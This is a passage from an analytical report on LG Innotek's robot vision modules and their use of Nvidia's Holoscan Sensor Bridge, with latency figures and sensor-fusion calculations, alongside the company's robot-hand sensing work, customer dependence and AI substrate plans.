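On 1 December 2026, at a conference in Washington, Nvidia announced that it was working with suppliers to produce more of its systems and components in the United States. It named Amkor, Corning, Lumentum, Micron, Texas Instruments, TSMC and Wistron as partners that are opening factories there. Together they supply chips, chip packaging, memory, glass, optical parts and servers, but none is a leading maker of ABF substrates.

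All the substrate sites that Nvidia has agreed to support are in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and two of the four suppliers are Taiwanese, like TSMC. Even an accelerator that TSMC makes and Amkor packages in Arizona will probably still use a substrate from East Asia.

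## How LG Innotek's cameras send data to Nvidia's robot computers

The 3-megapixel camera module and the multimodal vision system that LG Innotek showed in Berlin both send their data through Nvidia's Holoscan Sensor Bridge.

The accounts of LG Innotek's release by 권, Lee and EconoTimes give the camera's resolution but no other technical specifications, such as frame rate, bits per pixel, lidar range or measured delay, for either product. STMicroelectronics and Leopard Imaging have published more about their competing robot module. According to Hackster's *STMicro Partners with Leopard Imaging on a Three-In-One Smart Vision Platform*, it has a 5.1-megapixel image sensor and a lidar that measures distances of up to nine metres in almost 2,300 zones, up to 100 times a second. The best available guide to the speed of LG Innotek's products is how Holoscan Sensor Bridge performs with other cameras.

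### The usual path to the GPU

Each pixel on the image sensor in a robot's camera measures only red, green or blue light. The sensor reads out these values row by row and sends them over a short cable to a camera port on the robot's computer. Most such cameras use a format called MIPI CSI-2, which came from the phone industry.

Drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware, then place the rows in memory managed by the computer's general-purpose processor (CPU). An image signal processor fills in the missing colours and adjusts the brightness. Finally, the software passes the picture to memory that the GPU can use, and the AI model looks for the cup. NVIDIA describes this as the typical path for a MIPI camera on its computers.

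Copying the image takes little time. A 3-megapixel image with 12 bits per pixel is 4.5 megabytes, so a computer that copies 10 gigabytes a second needs less than half a millisecond. On Nvidia's Jetson computers, the CPU and GPU share memory chips, and some programs avoid the copy.

Waiting usually adds more delay. With a camera running at 60 frames a second, the software adds 16.7 milliseconds if it holds one complete image in a queue before processing it. A busy CPU can add more if it doesn't respond as soon as an image arrives.

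### The Sensor Bridge path

With Holoscan Sensor Bridge, the camera first sends the rows of the cup image to a nearby chip. In Nvidia's basic design, this chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A board from the American chipmaker Lattice uses two FPGAs, according to *What is a Holoscan Sensor Bridge*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum. One receives the camera's rows, and the other packs them for the network and sends them through two 10-gigabit Ethernet ports.

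The bridge divides the image into packets and sends them by UDP, a network protocol that does not wait for the receiver to confirm delivery. In NVIDIA's published packet layout, 74 bytes of headers and checksum surround the sensor data in each packet. With 4,096 bytes of data per packet, a 4.5-megabyte image would need about 1,100 packets.

A suitable network adapter writes the contents of each packet straight into GPU memory, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA). The CPU sets aside the memory beforehand but does not handle the packets.

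After the last packet of an image, the bridge sends a short extra packet with a frame number, a checksum and time stamps. According to NVIDIA, this packet alerts the computer that the data is ready. The CPU then wakes, and the software starts the next steps, such as filling in the colours and running the AI model. Lee's description of the technology as "bypassing the central processing unit" is therefore right about the image data, but in an ordinary application the CPU still controls the processing.

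UDP does not resend lost packets, so a program can compare the checksum with one computed from the data in memory to tell whether the whole image arrived. According to NVIDIA's *release notes* (2026), on computers where the CPU receives the packets, a loss can cause brief white streaks where old filler values remain in place of the missing pixels.

### Which computers can use the direct path

Whether the data really avoids the CPU depends on the computer. NVIDIA's *host setup* lists these configurations:

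| Computer | Typical use | How the data arrives |
|---|---|---|
| IGX | Industrial and medical machines | ConnectX network adapter writes it to GPU memory |
| DGX Spark | Desktop AI development | ConnectX network adapter writes it to GPU memory |
| Jetson AGX Thor | Humanoid and other robots | Built-in network port, using Camera-over-Ethernet (CoE) |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Older robots and devices | CPU receives it through the Linux operating system |
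| PC with an Nvidia graphics card | Development and testing | CPU, or a ConnectX adapter if the PC supports it |

Jetson Thor is the most relevant of these for LG Innotek's robot products. It uses a different packet format from the ConnectX adapters. Nvidia's release notes list receiving data directly through Thor's built-in port as a new feature in April 2026, six months before the Berlin event.

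The multimodal vision system also has to deliver lidar and radar data, which is not arranged like a picture. In *Enabling Zero-copy for Non-Video*, a developer asked on Nvidia's forum whether Thor's camera format could carry such data directly. Nvidia's June 2026 software probably made this easier by adding broader support for non-image data. It is unclear from the accounts of LG Innotek's release whether its lidar and radar data takes the direct path on Thor or goes through the CPU.

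### How much data the cameras produce

LG Innotek's module has about 3 million pixels. Assuming 12 bits per pixel and 60 frames a second, it produces

3,000,000 × 12 × 60 = 2.16 billion bits a second,

or 2.16 gigabits. Four such cameras produce 8.64 gigabits a second before overhead. At 30 frames a second they would need only half as much.

With 4,096 bytes of data per packet, the headers, checksum and gaps that Ethernet requires between packets add little, raising the total to about 8.85 gigabits. Four cameras would just fit through a 10-gigabit port.

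Nvidia's release notes give a data rate of about 6.5 gigabits a second for a 4K video stream with 10 bits per pixel and 60 frames a second. The visible pixels alone would take only 4.98 gigabits a second, so the actual stream is about 31% larger. Padding and extra rows outside the visible picture could account for some of the difference. If LG Innotek's cameras needed the same allowance, four of them would produce 11.3 gigabits a second and overload the port.

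An overloaded bridge drops data, and the software does not check in advance whether the network has enough capacity. To avoid losing data, a robot maker would have to use a second port, reduce the frame rate or send fewer bits per pixel.

### Measured delays

NVIDIA advertises an average delay of 10 microseconds from sensor to GPU, measured between a Lattice bridge board and an IGX T7000 computer. This must be the time for a small piece of data to cross the bridge, not a complete image, because a 10-gigabit connection carries only 12.5 kilobytes in 10 microseconds. Under the assumptions above, sending one 3-megapixel image would take 3.6 milliseconds.

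For a whole image, the camera causes most of the delay. Nvidia measured 19.4 milliseconds with a Sony IMX274 image sensor in 4K mode, a figure discussed in the forum thread *Latency discrepancy issue between HSB document and main website*. Reading the image out of the sensor took 15.8 milliseconds, and waking the CPU, processing the image and preparing it for display took the other 3.6. Nvidia staff confirmed that the measurement starts when the first row reaches the bridge, so it excludes the exposure before that. It ends when the software finishes, which may be before the picture appears on a screen.

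Other tests measure the delay from the camera to the screen. NVIDIA (2026) used a detector at the display and a light that the bridge switches on in time with the camera. In *Performance of the Holoscan Sensor Bridge*, RidgeRun, an engineering company that works with Nvidia's computers, used a second camera to film a timer and its image on a television. The Dutch chipmaker NXP published delays for its own bridge chip in *PERCEPTION PHYSICAL AI HOLOSCAN SENSOR BRIDGE*.

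| Measured by | Setup | Interval | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | IMX274, 1080p, 60 frames a second | Camera to screen | 16.2 ms |
| NVIDIA | STMicroelectronics VB1940 | Camera to screen | 42.7 ms |
| NXP | 4K camera, NXP i.MX 95 bridge, DGX Spark | Capture to processed image | 20.5 ms |
| RidgeRun | IMX274, 60 frames a second, Jetson AGX Orin | Camera to screen | 41.6 ms |

In Nvidia's tests, the VB1940, the image sensor in the STMicroelectronics and Leopard Imaging module, took 2.6 times as long as the IMX274. The VB1940 was running with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, while the IMX274 exposes them one after another. The software and frame rate may have differed too. A camera that uses Holoscan Sensor Bridge can still be fairly slow, so it is hard to estimate the delay of LG Innotek's module from the Nvidia technology alone.

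NXP's measurements support the view that the network accounts for a small part of the total delay. Capture and sending took 16.7 milliseconds, and the data was available on the receiving computer 0.8 milliseconds later, at 17.5 milliseconds. Image processing took another 3 milliseconds.

RidgeRun also connected an IMX274 camera directly to the Jetson's MIPI port and measured a delay of 135 milliseconds, more than three times the delay with Holoscan Sensor Bridge. Skipping the CPU cannot explain any of that improvement, because the Jetson AGX Orin receives Sensor Bridge data through the CPU. The MIPI test used different software, which included automatic exposure and colour correction, and at least two queues. The 93-millisecond difference is longer than five frames take at 60 frames a second, which suggests that images were waiting in those queues.

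Nvidia more modestly claims up to 1.5 times lower delay than MIPI cameras and up to 5 times lower than USB cameras. If Holoscan Sensor Bridge takes 17 milliseconds, the best case Nvidia gave in 2025, a MIPI camera would take 25.5. A robot maker that has already tuned its camera software can more realistically expect to save 8.5 milliseconds.

Nvidia has also begun to reduce the largest delay, the wait for the sensor to send every row. Its April 2026 software includes examples in which image processing starts on the first part of a picture while the rest is still arriving. This helps with steps such as colour correction, but an AI model that needs the whole picture still can't start until every row has arrived.

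### What a delay costs the robot

A hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. A robot guided by a picture that old could miss the handle of a cup. At the same speed, the hand travels 4.2 centimetres during RidgeRun's Sensor Bridge delay and 13.5 centimetres during the MIPI delay. The smaller advantage that Nvidia claims would reduce the distance by less than a centimetre.

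A faster connection also does not shorten the AI model's own computing time. If the model needs 60 milliseconds to find the cup and plan a movement, cutting the camera delay from 25.5 to 17 milliseconds reduces the total from 85.5 to 77 milliseconds, about 10%. The motors then need time to move the arm. A robot maker with a slow model would gain more from a smaller model or a faster GPU than from a new camera connection.

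Software can partly compensate for a known delay. If a time stamp shows that an image is 50 milliseconds old, the robot can estimate how far the cup has moved since then. This works well when the cup moves steadily, but badly when a person suddenly pulls it away. Variation in the delay also causes errors if the software assumes a fixed value. In Nvidia's IMX274 test, the delay ranged from 14.0 to 18.8 milliseconds, and the moving hand would travel almost 5 millimetres in the time between those two values.

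### Why combine cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records colour, shape and printed text in fine detail, but a single camera does not measure distance directly and works poorly in darkness and glare. Lidar measures distance, so it can locate the front and back of a cup. However, it has fewer measuring points than a camera has pixels, and glass or shiny surfaces can cause false readings. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain and fog more easily, and it can directly measure how fast an object is moving towards or away from it, but it records the object's shape much more coarsely.

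LG Innotek is collecting road data to improve how it combines cameras, lidar and radar. 황 reported in September 2026 that the company was running sensor-equipped cars around Seoul with the American software company Applied Intuition, and planned to have about 20 vehicles in South Korea by 2028. The companies use the cars to find conditions in which individual sensors perform poorly, such as a black car in heavy rain or bright light at the end of a tunnel. Some of this work should carry over to robots, although a humanoid's hands work at distances of centimetres, where automotive lidar and radar are less useful.

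Combining the readings requires a shared clock. If a robot turns its head at 90 degrees a second and the lidar reading is 20 milliseconds older than the camera image, the two views differ by 1.8 degrees. At a distance of 2 metres, the lidar would place the cup about 6 centimetres from where it appears in the image. The robot might then treat one cup as two or reach between the two positions.

Holoscan Sensor Bridge uses the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), a standard method for synchronizing clocks on a network. According to Nvidia's *Holoscan sensor bridge data latency*, the time stamps are within one microsecond of the computer's clock when PTP is set up properly. But Nvidia warned in its August 2025 release notes that this setup was "very touchy and error-prone" after a computer starts.

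Even with a perfect clock, Nvidia's time stamp does not give the exact time at which the camera captured the cup. It records when the first data from an image reaches the bridge, which is after the first row is exposed. If the camera exposes its rows in sequence, the bottom of the image also shows a later moment than the top. In the IMX274's 4K mode, the hand would move about 1.6 centimetres between the first row and the last. Software that combines the sensors' data has to correct for both effects.

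The readings also have to line up in space. A lidar beside a camera sees the cup from a slightly different position and angle. To convert a lidar point into the camera's coordinates, software calculates

p(camera) = R × p(lidar) + t

where p is the point's position, R is the rotation between the two sensors and t is the distance and direction from one to the other. It then works out which pixel the converted point falls on and attaches the lidar's distance to that part of the picture.

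Technicians find R and t by having both sensors measure the same target. An error of one degree in the rotation moves a point 2 metres away by 3.5 centimetres. LG Innotek puts the sensors in one rigid unit, which should help because the company can align them before delivery. A knock or a change in temperature could still shift them slightly, so a robot needs a way to check the alignment during use.

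### A serial link as an alternative

Robot makers can also connect cameras through Gigabit Multimedia Serial Link (GMSL), which is common in cars. A chip beside the camera converts the camera's MIPI signals into one fast stream, which travels to the computer over a long, thin cable. A second chip converts the stream back to MIPI, and the image then passes through the camera port and its drivers as usual.

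GMSL suits a robot whose cameras are far from its computer, and it needs no FPGA beside each camera. But the computer needs the matching receiver chip and a driver for each type of camera. Holoscan Sensor Bridge uses ordinary Ethernet for cameras, lidar and radar, so a robot maker can handle all of them with the same network equipment and similar software.

RidgeRun measured a delay of 185 milliseconds with the third generation of GMSL, compared with 41.6 milliseconds for Holoscan Sensor Bridge. This is weak evidence against GMSL, because RidgeRun used a different camera and an older version of Nvidia's software for the GMSL test. The GMSL chips pass data on as it arrives rather than storing whole images, so they are unlikely to cause much of the delay. With well-tuned software, GMSL's delay should be closer to Nvidia's estimate for MIPI cameras than to RidgeRun's result.

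### Dependence on Nvidia's platform

A camera built around Holoscan Sensor Bridge is most useful with an Nvidia computer. The direct path to GPU memory works only on configurations Nvidia supports, and developers write the software for each sensor using Nvidia's programming interface. A robot maker that switched to another company's processor would have to replace the receiving software and might lose the shorter delay.

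The camera hardware is less closely tied to Nvidia. The bridge sends its data over standard Ethernet, and Nvidia publishes the FPGA design as open source. Thor's camera format follows a planned industry standard, IEEE P1722B, which other chipmakers could also adopt. For a customer that does not use Nvidia, LG Innotek could probably keep the lens, image sensor and much of the housing and change only the bridge.

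Updates are a more immediate concern. Nvidia's release notes list five versions of the FPGA design between January 2025 and July 2026. The January 2025 update changed how the software identifies the boards, so the software could find a board only if both had been updated or neither had. A laboratory can update both in an afternoon, but a company with thousands of robots in factories has to test each update and install it on the cameras and computers together.

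## LG Innotek's robot customers and its own AI substrates

LG Innotek is turning to robots and AI substrates because it depends heavily on one smartphone maker. In the first nine months of 2026, a single customer accounted for 14.0 trillion won of its 17.4 trillion won in sales, or 80.4%, up from 78.7% a year earlier. The company's filing doesn't name the customer, but 권 presumes it is Apple (*LG이노텍, 3분기 누적 애플 매출 14조 '역대 최대'…의존도 80%*, 2026).

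### Large sales, thin profits

New iPhones raised LG Innotek's third-quarter revenue by 18.6% to 6.37 trillion won, but its operating profit fell by 53.4% to 94.8 billion won. The company blamed a sharp fall in the dollar between buying its materials and shipping the finished products (권, 2026, *LG이노텍, 3분기 매출 첫 6조 돌파…영업익은 53% 감소*). Its operating margin was already thin at about 3.8%, and extra costs of just over 2% of sales reduced it to 1.5%.

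Robot makers would be new customers for skills LG Innotek already has, such as designing small lenses and assembling them precisely with image sensors. In January 2026 its chief executive, Moon Hyuksoo, repeated a goal of getting 25% of sales from new businesses by 2030, according to Asiae's *LG Innotek President Moon Hyuksu* (2026).

Moon also said that robot parts already brought in tens of billions of won. Even 90 billion won would be only 0.4% of the company's 2025 sales of 21.9 trillion won (황, 2026, *LG이노텍 문혁수 사장, 상반기 보수 12억9700만원*). In March, though, Moon said the volume of humanoid parts was in the hundreds of units (Asiae, *President Moon Hyuksu of LG Innotek*). If 1,000 units brought in 10 billion won, each would cost 10 million won (about $6,600 at the June 2026 exchange rate), far more than a normal camera module. The sales figure may therefore include development fees or parts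 for other kinds of robots.

### From Boston Dynamics to Nvidia

On 12 May 2025, LG Innotek announced an agreement with Boston Dynamics, a Hyundai Motor Group company, to develop a vision system for the Atlas robot. LG Innotek develops a module that combines colour cameras with 3D sensors, and Boston Dynamics writes the software that processes the data (LG, 2025). They want Atlas to see in darkness and bad weather. The announcement gives no order volume or production date.

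Two months earlier, Moon had forecast that LG Innotek would start mass-producing humanoid parts in 2026 and that volumes would then grow tenfold each year, according to The Korea Times' *LG Innotek set to mass-produce parts for humanoid robots in 2026* (2025). Production began on time in July 2026, when the Paju factory started making camera modules for a North American humanoid start-up. 권 reports in the Korean newspaper ETNews that the order is for tens of thousands of modules and that each robot uses five to eight across its head and hands. An order of 50,000 would equip 6,250 to 10,000 robots.

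The Paju order is for a development version of the robot, and LG Innotek still has to win the order for the mass-production model that the customer is preparing. *LG이노텍, 파주서 휴머노이드 '눈' 양산…피지컬 AI 공략* (권, 2026) reports that LG Innotek also supplies other robot makers. The Paju plant previously made car cameras and 3D sensors for phones and headsets, and LG Innotek plans to make it the main factory for its physical AI sensors. The Gumi plant will remain the main site for phone cameras, according to 권.

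The price of the modules is not public. At an assumed 100,000 won each, 50,000 modules would bring in 5 billion won, about two hours of LG Innotek's average sales. LG Innotek may also gain a much larger customer. *LG Innotek accelerates camera, sensor biz for humanoid robots* (Nam, 2026) reported talks with an American company that planned to build a million humanoids a year, though LG Innotek would not confirm them. At five to eight cameras per robot and the same assumed price, that company would spend 500 to 800 billion won a year on cameras. This is at most 3.7% of LG Innotek's 2025 sales, and Nam expected the robot maker to use several camera suppliers.

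Camera modules alone are therefore unlikely to reduce the company's dependence on phones by 2030. This helps explain its interest in robot hands and units that combine several sensors, which could bring in more money per robot.

The October plans with Nvidia cover humanoid vision and robot hands. The next joint products are due at CES on 6–9 January 2027 and at GTC later that year. Nvidia's sensor connection doesn't appear in either account of the Paju order, so the order probably didn't come from the collaboration.

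Self-driving cars may become a large market sooner. LG Innotek supplies cameras for the robotaxis of Amazon-backed Zoox. Each robotaxi has more than twice as many cameras as a conventional car. Nam (2026), in *LG Innotek supplies camera modules for Zoox robotaxis*, expected the company to start producing modules for Tesla's Cybercab later in 2026.

LG Innotek also faces a familiar competitor, Samsung Electro-Mechanics. In July, *Samsung Electro-Mechanics starts pilot production of camera modules for humanoid robots* (Wang, 2026) relayed a report that the company was making trial batches of the modules in Vietnam.

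### What a robot hand needs to sense

When a robot's hand closes around a cup, its fingers hide the cup from the camera in its head. A small camera in the palm or wrist can still capture it, but needs a lens made for short distances. A lens with a focal length of 2 mm and an opening of 1 mm, focused at 1 metre, would blur each point on a cup 5 cm away into a spot about 38 micrometres wide on the image sensor. If the pixels are 2 micrometres wide, that spot is 19 pixels across, so fine details such as the edge of the handle disappear.

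Even a sharp picture doesn't show how firmly the hand must grip. Two fingers pressing on opposite sides of a cup can hold it only if

2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

where μ is the coefficient of friction, N is the force from each finger, m is the cup's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram cup with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs about 3.7 newtons from each finger. If the cup is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each finger has to press twice as hard. A robot that always used the higher force might crush a paper cup.

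When a robot holds a cup, tactile sensors in its fingertips measure where the fingers touch the cup and how the pressure spreads. If the cup starts to slip, the pressure pattern changes, and the robot can tighten its grip before the cup falls. Force sensors in the wrist or joints measure the total load, so the robot can tell how heavy the cup is or whether it has hit the table. The robot also needs to know the angle of each finger joint, which small position sensors beside the motors usually measure.

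LG Innotek has covered some of these needs:

| What the hand needs | What LG Innotek has announced or reportedly plans |
|---|---|
| Close-range vision | Cameras for the hands of its North American customer's robots, and joint work with Nvidia on robot hands |
| Touch and pressure | A tactile module with TDK, due for completion in 2027 |
| Total force at the wrist or joints | No separate sensor in these announcements |
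| Finger movement | Tiny actuators, expected at CES 2027 |

The tactile module comes from the July 2026 partnership with TDK. Nam (2026), in *LG Innotek, TDK partner on physical AI sensing*, describes it as a product for robot hands and arms. The 2027 date is from Choi (2026), in *LG Innotek Teams Up with Japan's TDK to Develop Robotic Eyes*. The partners also plan to put TDK's motion sensors inside a camera module, which LG expects to reduce blur and help a robot track its position when its camera is briefly blinded.

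*LG이노텍, 사람 손 닮아가는 로봇 기술…초소형 구동장치·촉각센서 공개* (이승우, 2026) reported on 4 December that LG Innotek would show robot-hand parts at CES, which it expected to be finger-joint actuators and tactile sensors. The company has some relevant experience, because phone cameras use tiny actuators to focus their lenses. But a robot finger has to press with several newtons thousands of times a day without wearing out, a much heavier load than moving a lens. 권 reports that in LG's own humanoid project, LG Electronics is responsible for the actuators and LG Innotek for the cameras and sensors.

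Asiae wrote that by January 2026 LG Innotek was already mass-producing actuators and tactile sensors for robot hands, whereas DigitalToday reported that the company was still reviewing whether to commercialise them. A tactile module was still in development six months later, which fits DigitalToday's account better.

### The June 2026 substrate announcement

LG Innotek also wants to make the large package substrates that Samsung Electro-Mechanics already sells. Its substrate business is substantial but consists mainly of small products for phones, including RF-SiP substrates, which hold a phone's radio parts, and FC-CSP substrates, which go under phone processors and memory. Its FC-BGA business is newer. *LG이노텍, 반도체 기판 만으로 2031년 영업익 1조 목표* (권, 2026) reports that this business was supplying two large technology companies in June 2026.

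On 16 June, LG Innotek said it was working with a North American technology company on AI substrates measuring more than 100 mm on each side. *LG Innotek to co-develop large AI substrate with Big Tech firm* (Nam, 2026) quotes Cho Ji-tae, head of the substrate division, as saying that several customers had "made financial commitments to secure our production capacity". The company expected "tangible results" by the end of the year. It planned to begin mass-producing FC-BGA substrates for server networks in the second half of 2026 and for AI training and inference in 2027.

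LG Innotek didn't name the technology company. It could be Nvidia, but AMD, Broadcom or a cloud company that designs its own chips would also fit the description. Nvidia did not include LG Innotek when it announced its substrate partners in October and November. This is only weak evidence that the company isn't Nvidia, because LG Innotek's large substrates were not yet in production and Nvidia might have had no reason to announce a joint development.

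The June investment figures can make LG Innotek's AI plans look larger than they are. The largest sum, about 1 trillion won, is for a new factory in Hai Phong, Vietnam. Nam reports that the factory will first make RF-SiP and FC-CSP substrates, and that LG Innotek planned to spend only "hundreds of billions of won" on FC-BGA. 钛媒体's *LG Innotek计划进一步扩产FCBGA基板* mentions an earlier commitment of 600 billion won at Gumi and talks with customers about a second round of investment for AI servers. Cho said then that the company would soon be able to announce the size of the second round.

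LG Innotek planned to build the Hai Phong factory between July 2026 and May 2027, according to Lee (2026) in *LG Innotek to expand chip substrate plant in Vietnam*. The factory will cover about 330,000 square metres, which cannot be compared with Samsung Electro-Mechanics' half-year capacity of 366,000 square metres because that figure measures substrate. 권 reports that the Gumi lines were running at full capacity in June, so additional capacity would be useful.

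### Progress since June

At a trade fair in Incheon in September, LG Innotek publicly showed an AI accelerator substrate larger than 100 mm for the first time. 헤럴드경제's *LG이노텍, AI 가속기용 고성능 기판 FC-BGA 최초 공개 [KPCA 쇼 2026]* (2026) reports that the company still aimed for mass production in 2027. It also showed glass-core technology, which it hopes to put into production in 2028. A month later, the US patent office published four LG Innotek patent applications for circuit boards and chip packages. 황's *LG이노텍, 美서 HBM 적용 패키지 특허 공개…AI 기판 IP 넓힌다* (2026) points out that publication doesn't mean that the office has granted the patents or that LG Innotek will make the products.

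The October results were less specific. LG Innotek attributed FC-BGA growth to substrates for PC processors, and 권's account doesn't mention the server-network products due in the second half of the year. The company said it would enter the AI accelerator and server substrate market in stages by 2028, which could mean a first product in 2027 and others later, but could also allow for a delay. LG Innotek was still reviewing additional investment four months after Cho had said that a figure would come soon. None of these later accounts names the June customer or reports a signed order.

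After the weak third quarter, the brokerages Daishin and Kiwoom lowered their target prices for LG Innotek's shares but remained positive about its substrate expansion as a source of growth, according to 김 (2026), in *LG이노텍, 3분기 영업익 반토막···목표가 하향에도 기판 성장 기대*.

### Catching up with established makers

Even counting all its phone substrates, LG Innotek's division is about half the size of Samsung Electro-Mechanics'. The nine-month figures for LG Innotek below come from 고지혜 (2026), *LG이노텍, 반도체 기판 약진···사업 수익구조 다변화*.

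| Substrate division | LG Innotek | Samsung Electro-Mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, third quarter of 2026 | 481.8 billion won | 939 billion won |
| Operating profit, first nine months of 2026 | 135.7 billion won | 369.4 billion won |
| Share of the company's operating profit | 21.3% | 26.2% |
| Planned spending on FC-BGA | 600 billion won at Gumi, plus further sums not yet fixed | 6.78 trillion won, plus Busan |
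| AI accelerator substrates | Mass production planned for 2027 | Already supplying |

LG Innotek wants its substrate division's annual profit to grow from 128.9 billion won in 2025 to 1 trillion won by 2031, or about 41% a year. It also aims for more than 3 trillion won in substrate revenue by 2030 (Chen, 2026, *LG Innotek expands Vietnam operations for AI packaging boom*). If revenue reached 4 trillion won in 2031, the profit target would still require a 25% margin. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' substrate division had a margin of 15.2% in the first nine months of 2026, during a shortage. LG Innotek would therefore need both a large share of the most profitable products and continued high prices.

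LG Innotek's AI substrates must pass its customers' tests before it can sell them in volume. If it began joint development in mid-2026, starting production in 2027 leaves between six and eighteen months to finish the design, pass those tests and prepare the production line. Work done before June may make this feasible. Samsung Electro-Mechanics has an advantage here because its customers have already approved some of its AI substrates.

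The established makers are also likely to have higher yields, because they have had more time to find the causes of defects. In the earlier example of a 100 mm substrate with twenty layers, a success rate of 96.7% per layer gave about 13 good substrates per panel. A newcomer with a rate of 95.7% would get about 10, so each good substrate would cost around 23% more to make, even with the same machines and materials. LG Innotek's work on PC substrates should help, but PC substrates are smaller and have fewer layers.

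The shortage still gives LG Innotek an opportunity. Cho said most substrate makers had sold their capacity through 2029 under binding contracts with strong penalties. Customers who cannot get enough from those makers have a reason to help a new supplier through testing, and may accept its higher costs.

This advantage could shrink quickly. Much of the capacity Nvidia is supporting elsewhere opens around 2028, so a one-year delay would bring LG Innotek into the market just as its larger competitors expand. Its customers' financial commitments could protect it if they include guaranteed purchases, but the company has not published their terms.
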